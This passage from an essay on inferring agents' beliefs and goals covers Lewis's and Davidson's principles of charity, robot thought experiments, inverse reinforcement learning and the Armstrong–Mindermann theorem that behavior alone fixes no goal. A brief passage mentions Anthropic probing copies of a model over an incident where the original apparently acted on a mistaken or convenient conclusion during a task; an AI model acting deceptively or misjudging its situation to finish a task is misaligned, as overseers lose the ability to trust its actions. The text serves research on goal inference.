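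Richard Grandy had proposed a similar correction to charity in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973). His *principle of humanity* requires an interpretation on which the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar to our own as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is holding a martini glass full of water and is not a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, is drinking a martini and is a philosopher. An interpreter who only maximized true beliefs would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes Paul to be wrong about the man in front of him, since anyone might make that mistake.

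Under both Grandy's rule and Lewis's, an interpreter ascribes reasonable beliefs, whereas under crude charity the interpreter ascribes true ones. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a special case of a rule to ascribe *explicable* beliefs and practices. He argues that the two rules coincide early in an investigation. An interpreter who knows nothing yet about a community's history cannot explain any particular error, so it is natural to start by assuming agreement.

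### The rules applied to the robots

The robot now turns left at the fork, where the depot is on the left and the charger is on the right. In the first case, the interpreter knows that the robot's only information is a misprinted map that swaps the two labels. In the second, the map is correct. In the third, nobody knows what map the robot has. The table shows what each rule implies the robot wants, assuming it wants either the depot or the charger.

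| Rule | Misprinted map | Correct map | No known history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization alone | Either | Either | Either |
| Rationalization and crude charity (true beliefs) | Depot | Depot | Depot |
| Rationalization and Davidson's charity, with allowance for explicable error | Charger | Depot | Depot, provisionally |
| Rationalization and Lewis's charity | Charger | Depot | No answer yet |
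| Rationalization and Grandy's humanity | Charger | Depot | No answer yet |

Rationalization alone never separates the two explanations, because it places no condition on how the robot formed its beliefs. Crude charity separates them, but it leads us to misinterpret the charger-seeker. We would have to attribute to the robot the belief that the depot is on the left, which contradicts the only map it has ever seen. The other three rules avoid this mistake because they take the map into account.

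The right-hand column reflects a gap in the interpreter's knowledge. Lewis's imaginary interpreter would not have this gap, because it is given the physical facts, which include the robot's history. A real observer could use statistics instead. If one map in a thousand is misprinted and the robots are equally likely to want the depot or the charger, a left turn makes it 99.9 percent likely that this robot wants the depot. But if 999 robots in every thousand want the charger, the same left turn makes the two goals equally likely. The answer therefore depends as much on what robots usually want as on how often maps are wrong.

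Robots 1 and 2 are harder, because each is a candidate description of a robot that wants to charge. Robot 1 assigns the left a probability of 0.8 and values both sides equally. Robot 2 assigns the left a probability of 0.2, with values of 4 for the left and 0.25 for the right, and makes the same choices as Robot 1. Suppose an observer has learned from a robot's trades that a left turn is worth four times as much to it as a right turn.

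Suppose also that the robot's only evidence is a map from a printer that prints four out of five maps correctly, and that the robot had no prior reason to favor either side. If the map shows the charger on the left, a reasonable robot would assign a probability of 0.8 to the charger being there. Robot 1 then has reasonable beliefs and ordinary values, and satisfies both of Lewis's rules perfectly.

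If the map correctly shows the charger on the right, a reasonable robot would give the left a probability of only 0.2. With ordinary values, it would find a right turn four times as attractive as a left turn. The observed robot has the opposite preference, so its ratio of left to right is 16 times too high, and the interpreter has to put that factor somewhere:

- Robot 1 has ordinary values, but its odds on the left are 16 times what the map supports.
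- Robot 2 has exactly the beliefs the map supports, but values charging 16 times as much on the left as on the right.
- A robot with a probability of 0.5 and values of 1.6 and 0.4 splits the difference. Its odds are 4 times too high, and so is its ratio of values.

Charity about beliefs favors Robot 2 here, while charity about desires favors Robot 1, and Lewis doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. He accepts that when no interpretation fits all the constraints, several compromises may be equally good and there may be no fact about which is correct. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

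Davidson was less troubled by ties. He compared equally well-fitting interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison doesn't suit the depot-seeker and the charger-seeker, because they would go different ways if given a corrected map. It suits Robots 1 and 2 better, because they respond alike to every sensor reading. But one of them thinks the charger is probably on the left and the other thinks it is probably on the right, which seems too large a difference to be only a choice of scale.

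### Fit over all possible evidence

The rules in Lewis's 1974 paper were not his final theory. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) reconstructs the final theory from about a dozen later articles and Lewis's letters, and argues that many critics have attacked the wrong target. Lewis came to think that the 1974 paper was "too behaviouristic". He had written it as part of a conversation with Davidson and had conceded too much.

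In the later theory, the main constraints are *principles of fit*. They connect beliefs and desires to everything the agent would do on any evidence it might receive, including evidence it never will. Lewis gives a simplified version. Let $P$ represent the agent's dispositions to form beliefs and $U$ its basic values. If evidence $e$ would lead the agent to do $b(e)$, then $P$ and $U$ fit only if

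$$b(e)\text{ maximizes }\sum_{s}P(s\mid e)\,U(b,s)\quad\text{for every possible }e$$

Here $P(s\mid e)$ is the probability of $s$ after the agent has learned $e$. The second requirement is that if $P$ and $U$ describe the agent now, then $P(\cdot\mid e)$ and the same $U$ must describe the state it would be in after learning $e$. An interpreter therefore can't choose a convenient new set of beliefs each time the agent acts. An interpretation of the agent's present state also limits how the interpreter may describe the states it might have reached through a different history.

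Elliott uses this to correct a popular picture of Lewis's view, in which three voters rank every interpretation of Karl. Ms. Charity considers only whether his beliefs suit his actual evidence, Ms. Rationalization only whether they make sense of his actual behavior, and Ms. Naturalness only whether the things he believes and wants are natural rather than contrived. None of them considers what Karl would have done if he had seen something else. But being afraid of clowns partly means being ready to run from red noses and silly shoes, and Karl can have that fear even if he never meets a clown.

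The depot-seeker and the charger-seeker both turn left on the evidence they have actually received. With the change, fit also covers what they would do if they saw a corrected map. Provided they would learn from the map, only the charger-seeker would then turn right, so fit can distinguish them without any assumption about what robots ought to want.

Fit can't distinguish Robots 1 and 2. As long as they agree on how reliable each piece of evidence is, the difference in their probabilities will offset the difference in their utilities whatever they learn. Lewis expected such ties and thought that fit alone would leave an agent's beliefs and desires very badly underdetermined. To break the ties, he added *principles of humanity*, which create a presumption in favor of some basic desires and starting opinions. People's tastes vary, he wrote, but "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be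 unintelligible". He also put limits on strange contents of belief and desire, such as wanting one thing if you were born on a Monday and something else otherwise.

The principle of humanity makes the choice between Robots 1 and 2 easier to state but no easier to settle. Robot 1 sees a map that is right four times in five and that correctly shows the charger on the right, but it still thinks the charger is on the left with a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, its odds for the left before it saw the map must have been 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Robot 2 started with even odds. An interpreter must decide which is stranger, a robot that was 94 percent sure of the charger's position before it had any evidence, or one that values a charge 16 times as much on the left. Most people would probably find Robot 1 less strange, since machines often leave the factory with bad default settings.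 But that judgment relies on knowledge about machines, which an interpreter can't get from how well each explanation fits the robot's behavior.

The standard of rationality here is fairly low. Elliott stresses that Lewis did not expect anyone to meet the mathematical standards of ideal belief and choice. Lewis takes his principles from folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds, according to which people are more rational than not.

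### Interpreting the kind before the individual

Lewis made another change in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He now thought he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation, unless Karl was the only one of his kind. The interpreter should look for the scheme for matching physical states to beliefs and desires that does best across Karl's whole kind, and then apply it to Karl.

Lewis's example is a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. Suppose a defective 58C can enter this state, but the state doesn't have its usual effects. Nothing about that calculator on its own would justify reading the state as a stored number. Lewis thinks we should still say the number is in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in a normal 58C. Similarly,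 Karl might believe he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief. He only has to be in the state that plays the role of this belief in people generally.

In the resulting procedure, as Elliott lays it out, the interpreter first states the principles of fit and humanity and uses them to define beliefs and desires by their typical causes and effects. The interpreter then finds the physical states that have roughly those causes and effects in Karl's kind, and only then checks which of these states Karl is in.

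Suppose the warehouse has 500 robots of one model. In 499 of them, surveyors enter a certain code on the map when they find a charger on the left, and the code sends a robot left when its battery is low. The last robot has a faulty battery gauge and turns left at random times. An interpreter could learn very little from its movements, but if it carries the same code, Lewis's theory implies that it too believes the charger is on the left.

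It seems odd that what Karl believes should depend on what goes on inside other people. Lewis shared this intuition, but he also thought that a mental state must occasionally be able to lack its usual causes or effects, as in the defective calculator, and he saw no way to satisfy both intuitions completely. His compromise keeps the dependence small by requiring exceptions to be rare, so in most cases an individual's states do have their usual causes and effects.

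### Whether any behavior would satisfy the rules

In the first volume of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that charity and rationalization are "trivially confirmed" whatever Karl does. If he does something that looks irrational, an interpreter can always suppose that the action efficiently served some hidden desire. Applying the rules consistently would mean ascribing such unknown desires to ourselves as well.

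Rationalization on its own does not rule out any behavior. Whatever Karl, the agent being interpreted, does, he maximizes expected utility if what he wants most is to do exactly that. He also maximizes it if he is indifferent to everything. Charity is supposed to prevent this by limiting the desires that Lewis's interpreter can attribute to Karl. For example, if Karl starves even though he knows the food in front of him is safe and has no reason to fast, no combination of reasonable beliefs and ordinary values will explain his behavior.

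Elliott's reconstruction seems to offer a second defense, because it is harder to fit an agent's responses to all possible evidence than to fit one action. Suppose a robot has a sensor that reports "left" or "right". The robot turns left after either report but turns right when the sensor is off. If it cares only about where it ends up and where the charger is, and is never indifferent, then no fixed set of beliefs and values fits this behavior. Turning left would be better after either report, so it must also be better with no report.

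But this defense depends on a limit to what the robot may care about. If an interpreter may suppose that the robot also values turning right whenever its sensor is off, that interpretation fits its behavior perfectly. Fit with behavior can rule out an interpretation only after the principles of humanity have ruled out desires like that one. Piper's objection therefore fails against Lewis's theory as a whole, but it shows that the theory depends on assumptions about what agents normally want, which can't be derived from behavior.

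Piper anticipates an answer of this kind and objects to charity itself. In her chapter on the belief-desire model, she denies that people share a system of basic values that Lewis's rule could use. She says their desires overlap on food and shelter but mostly diverge beyond that, so charity is too strict to fit the variety of real people. She argues that loosening it to cover everyone's values would make it pointless to state as a constraint, because it would no longer rule anything out.

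This dilemma is less severe for Lewis's later theory, because even a weak presumption can decide between explanations that are otherwise equal. For example, someone can doubt that all human societies share a full set of values and still think that a craving for mud needs a better explanation than a craving for food.

### Massive error and alien values

Critics also object that charity settles arguments by stipulation. McGinn argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if interpretation required charity, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds could not arise, which he considers absurd because people plainly have such doubts. He would rather start with what a person perceives and then ascribe beliefs and meanings.

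Davidson accepted the consequence that McGinn found absurd. According to Cavell, he held that general skeptical claims are unintelligible, because a creature can have thoughts only if it has a concept of error and communicates with others about a shared world. The view still has defenders. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) agrees with Davidson that charity is not optional, and draws on Stanley Cavell to explain why.

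Lewis's charity does not need this defense, because it requires beliefs to suit the evidence, and evidence can mislead an agent about almost everything. For example, a robot's makers might train it only in a simulated warehouse and then move it, without any sign of the change, to a real building with the opposite layout. Lewis's interpreter can say that the robot is wrong about the position of nearly every shelf. An interpreter who followed Davidson on the causes of belief might reply that the robot's beliefs were about the simulated shelves and were mostly true of them, though both interpreters would predict the same collisions in the real building.

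Alien values are a more serious difficulty, because Lewis's rules include a presumption against them. Piper writes that charity offers the "comforting supposition" that Karl is basically just like us, and so hides the differences that made him hard to understand. Lewis foresaw the complaint that the interpreter would be judging Karl by their own opinions, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

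That is a fair reply to someone who wants an interpreter with no opinions, but Piper's worry is that the interpreter's opinions may be wrong about Karl. Elliott's reconstruction answers this better because it puts fit first and uses the principle of humanity mainly to break ties. Suppose a creature keeps collecting saucers of mud after seeing evidence that mud will not feed it, cool it or please anybody. At some point, ordinary desires fit its behavior only if it has learned nothing from the evidence, and a craving for mud becomes the better explanation.

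However, such a remedy is unavailable when two explanations fit all possible evidence equally well, as they do for Robots 1 and 2. The choice between them then rests entirely on the presumption that the agent has ordinary values. This is usually harmless with people, but when an AI's goals are in question, it means assuming part of the answer. An interpreter who always prefers ordinary goals will tend to find false beliefs, and may keep correcting a robot's map when the problem is its goals.

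### What kind an AI belongs to

Lewis's theory requires the interpreter to assign an agent to a kind, and it is not clear what kind an AI belongs to. The candidates for a language model include all running copies of the same network, all versions that its developer trained from the same starting point, and all language models. The choice can change which belief an internal state counts as. For example, if further training has changed the state's effects, it may count as one belief when the interpreter considers the whole family of models and as another when the interpreter considers only the newest version.

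Lewis expected hard cases like this and did not think his criteria would always settle them. To the extent that the possible kinds give conflicting interpretations, what the individual believes is indeterminate. One could ascribe only the beliefs that all the interpretations share or, more daringly, all the beliefs that any of them includes. He also allowed that people's brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contained only Karl and versions of him in other possible circumstances. He would then accept an interpretation of Karl alone, but only because there was no wider kind to use.

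This last option suits an AI system better than a person, because engineers can produce the other versions by copying a network and giving each copy different evidence. Anthropic's test with separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 worked this way. In Lewis's terms, the copies supplied the inductive method, and Anthropic could compare the conclusions they drew from the incident's computer outputs with the conclusion the original acted on. The copies mostly concluded that the systems were real, which counts against an innocent mistake, although unlike the original, they had no task to finish.

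But copies also share defects. If all 500 warehouse robots have the same misprinted map, comparing one with the rest will not reveal the error. An interpreter would have to look at how the maps were produced, or at what the robots do when somebody corrects the maps.

Finding values that an AI shares with us is harder than finding a kind it belongs to. Lewis's principles are part of what he calls a general theory of *persons*, and he considers it well confirmed that nearly all human beings fit that theory. Nobody has confirmed that machines do. Language models learn from human writing, which gives them something like our evidence and perhaps some of our habits of inference. They also learn what people want, but a system can predict what people want without wanting the same things.

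Lewis's principle of charity also depends on separating Karl's evidence, which changes his beliefs, from the training that changes his inductive method and basic values. This distinction is harder to draw for a neural network, because a single training process changes all three by adjusting the same weights. Suppose a robot has been penalized for every right turn it has made. It may have come to believe that chargers are on the left, or it may have come to like the left. To apply charity, the interpreter has to know whether the penalties were evidence about the warehouse or training that changed the robot's values.

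In one of the essays that Cavell summarizes, Davidson argues that knowing a computer's program, like knowing the physiology of an animal's nervous system, is not enough to justify ascribing thoughts. An engineer may find that goals or strategies "can be represented in the system", but it does not follow that the system has them. For that, Davidson requires a history of dealings with other speakers and with objects that both they and the interpreter can observe. A warehouse robot has at least dealt with chargers, while a model that has only processed text has had much less contact with the things its words are about. Davidson's argument therefore gives an interpreter less reason to credit the model with a goal or a mistake.

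## The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring goals

Philosophers concluded that interpreting an agent's behavior requires assumptions. Machine-learning researchers reached a similar conclusion by trying to write algorithms that infer goals and proving how little such algorithms can learn without assumptions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its older ambiguities

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for an observer who assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and knows the environment, including the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.

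Suppose that rewards attach to states, and let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Ng and Russell proved that $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))-T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V^{\pi}(s')\ge 0$$

In words, the chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Each inequality excludes some reward functions, but a large set usually remains. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb picks one candidate but gives no evidence that the candidate is right.

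Amin and Singh (2016) sort the ambiguities into two classes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way we write rewards down. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each never changes which policy is best. They also put constant rewards in this class, since every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward.

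*Experimental* ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one new maze, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also gives some information about how much it values each.

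An experimenter who can build any environment can remove all of the experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and the algorithm adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. This is close to Ramsey's method of measuring utility, except that the experimenter sets the probabilities directly.

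Observing an agent in more environments cannot remove representational ambiguity. Rescaling the reward is harmless. The constant reward is harder to dismiss, but *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this problem depends on assuming the agent acts exactly optimally. If the observer instead assumes that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, then an agent with a constant reward would choose at random, so seeing a robot turn left nearly every time rules that reward out. For such noisy agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

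All these results assume that the agent knows how its environment works. An experimenter who moves a wall, for example, assumes the agent knows it has moved. An experimenter who used Amin and Singh's algorithm on the charger-seeker, whose map swaps the charger and the depot, would conclude that the robot wanted the depot. Testing the robot in more warehouses would only strengthen this wrong conclusion if its map of each one had the same two labels swapped.

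### Any goal can explain any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat a planner as a function $p$ from reward functions to policies, and call a planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$.

The proof consists of naming one. Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$, as required.

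For the warehouse robot, this planner turns left at the fork whether the robot wants the depot, the charger or a can of oil. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce $\pi$ will produce it for some reward function. An observer who knows the whole policy therefore can't rule out any goal, and can rule out only the planners that never produce this policy. New environments don't help, because a planner may prescribe any behavior in those too.

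A probabilistic version shows what the observer is missing. To judge how well a goal explains a policy, they have to average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann note that this quantity is undefined without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't help. If there are $N$ possible reward functions and $K$ possible policies, there are $K^{N}$ planners, and $K^{N-1}$ of them map any given $R$ to $\pi$. The observed policy then has the same probability, $1/K$, under every goal, so observing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the agent's goals.

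In a LessWrong post, Armstrong gives an example of an agent whose program is known. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips the switch back. At least three descriptions fit everything the agent will ever do. The first is that the agent likes the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. The second is that it likes the second button and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. The third is that the switch changes which button it enjoys.

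### The risk of acting on an inferred goal

People often infer goals in order to help. Suppose an assistant machine has seen a robot turn left and must now carry it to either the depot or the charger. Arriving at the place it wants is worth 1 to the robot, and arriving at the other place is worth −1. If the assistant chooses the depot and the robot wanted the charger, the robot gets −1 when it could have had 1. The difference of 2 is the assistant's *regret*. In general, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is the return of the best policy for the true reward function minus the return of $\pi$:

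$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}$$

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a lower bound on regret for machines that learn their goals through an unreliable signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to inferred goals. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

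The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap between the best return, $M$, and the worst, $m$. That gap is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy earns $v$ under $R$, its regret is $M-v$. Under $-R$ every return changes sign, so the best possible return is $-m$, the policy earns $-v$, and its regret is $v-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so one of them must be at least half the largest possible regret.

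An assistant that tosses a coin achieves the limit exactly. Its expected return is 0 whichever place the robot wants, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum of 2. An assistant that acts on an inferred goal can do worse, because its regret is 2 if the true goal is the reverse of the one it inferred.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could ignore the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the faulty reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking.

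The limit concerns only the worst case, so it does not imply that an assistant will probably fail. If nine robots in ten want the charger, the assistant should carry an unknown robot to the charger and will usually be right. But it can't have learned that proportion from behavior alone, because someone must first have decided how to infer the other robots' goals from what they did.

### False beliefs about what actions do

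Suppose that, instead of ignoring its reward function, an agent plans perfectly to maximize it, and its only fault is that some of its beliefs are false. If rewards depend only on states and the agent may believe anything about the effects of its actions, then for every policy and every reward function, some set of beliefs still makes the policy optimal.

The derivation is elementary. Take any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, and let $s^{+}$ be the state with the highest reward and $s^{-}$ the state with the lowest. Suppose the agent believes that in every state, the action $\pi$ chooses leads to $s^{+}$ and every other action leads to $s^{-}$. If it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, it expects a return of

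$$R(s)+\gamma R(s^{+})+\gamma^{2}R(s^{+})+\dots$$

No outcome could be better, because no state has a higher reward than $s^{+}$. A single departure from $\pi$ would put the agent in the worst state, $s^{-}$, for one step and reduce its return, discounted to the moment of choice, by $\gamma\,[R(s^{+})-R(s^{-})]$.

A robot that circles the same four aisles all day may therefore want only to charge, and believe at every corner that the next turn leads to the charger. A robot that learned from experience would soon give up this belief, but some false beliefs would survive any amount of experience. Suppose the robot correctly predicts what will happen as long as it keeps circling, but falsely believes that leaving its route would strand it forever in the worst state. Circling can't be worse than that, so it is optimal given the robot's beliefs. The robot never leaves its route, so it won't discover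 its error unless somebody pushes it off the route or shows it what happens to a robot that leaves.

This result can fail when rewards are attached to actions, because a belief about where an action leads doesn't change the reward for the action itself. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for wear with each left turn, loses nothing with each right turn, and has no other rewards. Turning right forever scores 0, and no belief about what lies to the left can raise the value of a left turn above −1. If the robot turns left, either it plans badly or this is not its reward function. Turning left would make sense if the robot also got 10 points for charging and expected to find the charger on the left.

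Armstrong and Mindermann assign rewards to pairs of states and actions, so they could not prove their theorem using only planners that plan perfectly from false beliefs. To explain why a robot whose only goal is to avoid wear turns left, they need a planner that chooses an action even though it could tell that the action is worse.

The escape depends on a further assumption. Everitt and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can turn rewards for actions into rewards for states by adding detail to the states. The robot would then be penalized for being in the state of having just turned left. If the robot can have any beliefs about the effects of its actions, it might believe that turning left does not put it in that state. An observer who rules this out is assuming that the robot at least knows which way it is turning.

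### False beliefs about a hidden state

The observer can learn more if the agent knows what each action would do in each possible state and is unsure only about which state it is in. Suppose the robot at the fork has three options, and the table shows how much each is worth to the robot.

| Action | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A: turn left | 1 | 0 |
| B: turn right | 0 | 1 |
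| C: stay and use a weak socket | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the robot gives probability $p$ to the charger being on the left, A is worth $p$, B is worth $1-p$ and C is worth 0.4. Either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least 0.5, so C is never the best choice. A robot that plans perfectly and still chooses C can't have these values, whatever it believes about the charger.

C fails because tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0.5 in both states, more than C is worth in either. Game theorists say that the coin toss *dominates* C. *Justifiability and Dominance*, a set of lecture slides by Battigalli (2026), gives the general result, the Wald-Pearce lemma. When there are finitely many actions and states, an action is optimal under some belief if and only if no other action, and no random mixture of actions, is better in every state. The statistician Abraham Wald found a related result in the 1940s, and the economist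 David Pearce "discovered for the last time" the lemma itself in 1984, as Battigalli puts it.

One direction of the lemma is easy. If a mixture is better than C in every state, it is better on average whatever the probabilities, so at least one of the actions in it must be better too. For the other direction, let $D(\alpha,\mu)$ be the gain the agent would expect from switching from C to the mixture $\alpha$ if it held belief $\mu$. C is optimal under some belief exactly when

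$$\min_{\mu}\max_{\alpha}D(\alpha,\mu)\le 0$$

and C is undominated exactly when

$$\max_{\alpha}\min_{\mu}D(\alpha,\mu)\le 0$$

In the second formula, checking every belief amounts to checking every state, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value being averaged. The two left-hand sides are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the two conditions always hold or fail together. For the robot, both left-hand sides equal 0.1, the coin toss's advantage over C.

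Choosing C also rules out the less ordinary values of Robot 2 from the earlier example. Multiplying the table's two columns by Robot 2's weights, 4 and 0.25, leaves the coin toss ahead of C in both columns. If the robot had chosen A instead, both versions would remain possible, and the observer could not tell, as before, which was correct.

The same reasoning can measure a preference without assuming anything about the agent's information. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, imagine a firm that must bet on one of two technologies. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait, which multiplies its eventual payoff by a factor $\delta$ below 1. Choosing by coin toss today has an expected payoff of 4, while waiting pays at most $5\delta$. If a firm that plans well chooses to wait, $\delta$ must therefore be at least 0.8, whatever the firm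 believed about the technologies.

Sequences of choices need more care because beliefs can change between choices. In another of De Oliveira and Lamba's examples, a firm pays 1 to start a project and then pulls out, although it would have been better off in every state had it never started. A rational firm could do this if it got good news at first and bad news later. A second payment of 1 would have completed the project, for a net gain of 2 in good conditions or a net loss of 2 in bad ones. De Oliveira and Lamba show that at most two-thirds of a large population of such firms can rationally start and pull out, because the other firms' gains have to make up for the losses. That limit assumes the firms' expectations are right on average. If all the firms were too optimistic at the start, they might all pull out.

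A refutation can be weaker if the observer knows only amounts, because the numbers in the table have to be utilities. If 0.4 is an amount of charge and the robot dislikes risk, its utility might be the square root of the amount. The socket would then be worth about 0.63 and become the best choice at even odds. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) proves that greater aversion to risk, or to not knowing the right probabilities, enlarges the set of actions that some belief can justify.

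The list of states matters even more. A third state could be that somebody has moved the charger away and upgraded the weak socket, so that C is worth 1 and both turns are worth 0. If the robot otherwise considers left and right equally likely, giving this state a probability of only 1/11 makes C as good as either turn. If an observer lets the agent consider enough states like this, the agent can again believe anything about what its actions do, and the observer can't rule out any goal.

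For this reason, researchers who allow for false beliefs usually restrict what the agent can be wrong about. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), which models a task of catching fireflies in virtual reality, assumes that the agent knows the task's basic structure and can be wrong only about its parameters.

### Whether the theorem is trivial

The theorem's proof is one line long, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it "trivial". Critics say the result is trivial too, because it depends on planners that nobody would take seriously. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper saw little novelty in the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues had already shown that a learner cannot succeed if it assumes nothing about how a signal distorts the true reward. Here the planner takes the place of the faulty signal. The reviewer thought the paper's real contribution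 was its other main result, that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the first theorem is unsurprising, since it assumes nothing about planners. But the theorem applies to human observers as much as to algorithms, and people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not get from watching behavior. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they include assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principle of charity would be one example.

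A reader of Armstrong's post argued that such assumptions are easy to find. That morning, the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when they could have hurt themselves. That one choice seems enough to reject the idea that they want the opposite of what they do, or that they want nothing. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others would remain, and that nobody had specified the obvious constraints in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work. Skalse and Abate also suggest that the task is large, since a complete account of how human preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

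The results on false beliefs support Armstrong here. The critics are right that we should rule out a planner that ignores its goals, but behavior can reveal just as little about the goals of a perfect planner if its beliefs about its actions are unrestricted and rewards attach to states. The observer also has to say which beliefs are too absurd to ascribe. Doing so rules out some goals, as the example of the robot at the weak socket shows. The theorem's conclusion that behavior rules out no goals therefore holds only if the observer makes no assumptions.

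An assumption that sounds safe can also be false. Another reader suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Someone replied that human actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that relied on the assumption would then have to infer that people wanted that future.

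## Whether preferring the simplest explanation helps

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. An observer who needs an assumption about planners might try this one first, because it applies equally to people and robots and assumes nothing about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule fails here, although it is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem in other parts of machine learning. Some of the shortest explanations of a policy are useless, and the exact reverse of the true explanation is about as short as the true one.

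### Measuring simplicity

The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a programming language $L$, the complexity $K_L(x)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in $L$ that outputs a description of $x$. A policy of turning left at each of a thousand forks has low complexity, because a short program can repeat one instruction. If a robot instead chose its thousand turns by tossing a coin, the shortest program would usually be little shorter than a list of the turns, which takes about a thousand bits.

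A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into weights. It gives each planner-reward pair the weight

$$w(p,R)=2^{-K_L(p,R)}$$

so every additional bit halves the weight, and an explanation that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. Observing the policy eliminates the pairs that don't produce it, and the others keep their relative weights.

The lengths depend on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if it includes a translator, so switching languages changes any complexity by at most the length of the translator. That length is the same for every $x$, but it can be arbitrarily large.

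### Three explanations that explain nothing

A *degenerate pair* reproduces a policy exactly without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three for any policy $\pi$, using reward functions that give a number to each action in each state:

1. The *indifferent planner* with zero reward, $(p_\pi,0)$. This is the planner from the no-free-lunch proof, with a reward of 0 for everything. The robot turns left but wants nothing.
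2. The *greedy planner* with a reward for whatever the policy does, $(p_g,R_\pi)$. The reward $R_\pi(s,a)$ is 1 if $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The robot turns left because turning left here is what it wants.
3. Both of these reversed, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the *lowest* reward. The robot hates every turn it makes and always makes the turn it hates.

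All three are nearly as short as an explanation can be. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that produces $\pi$. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do so has some fixed length $a$, so

$$K_L(\pi)\le K_L(p,R)+a$$

No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy it explains. In the other direction, a program that computes the policy needs only a fixed number of extra bits, $b$, to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the extra instruction is "ignore the reward and return this policy", so

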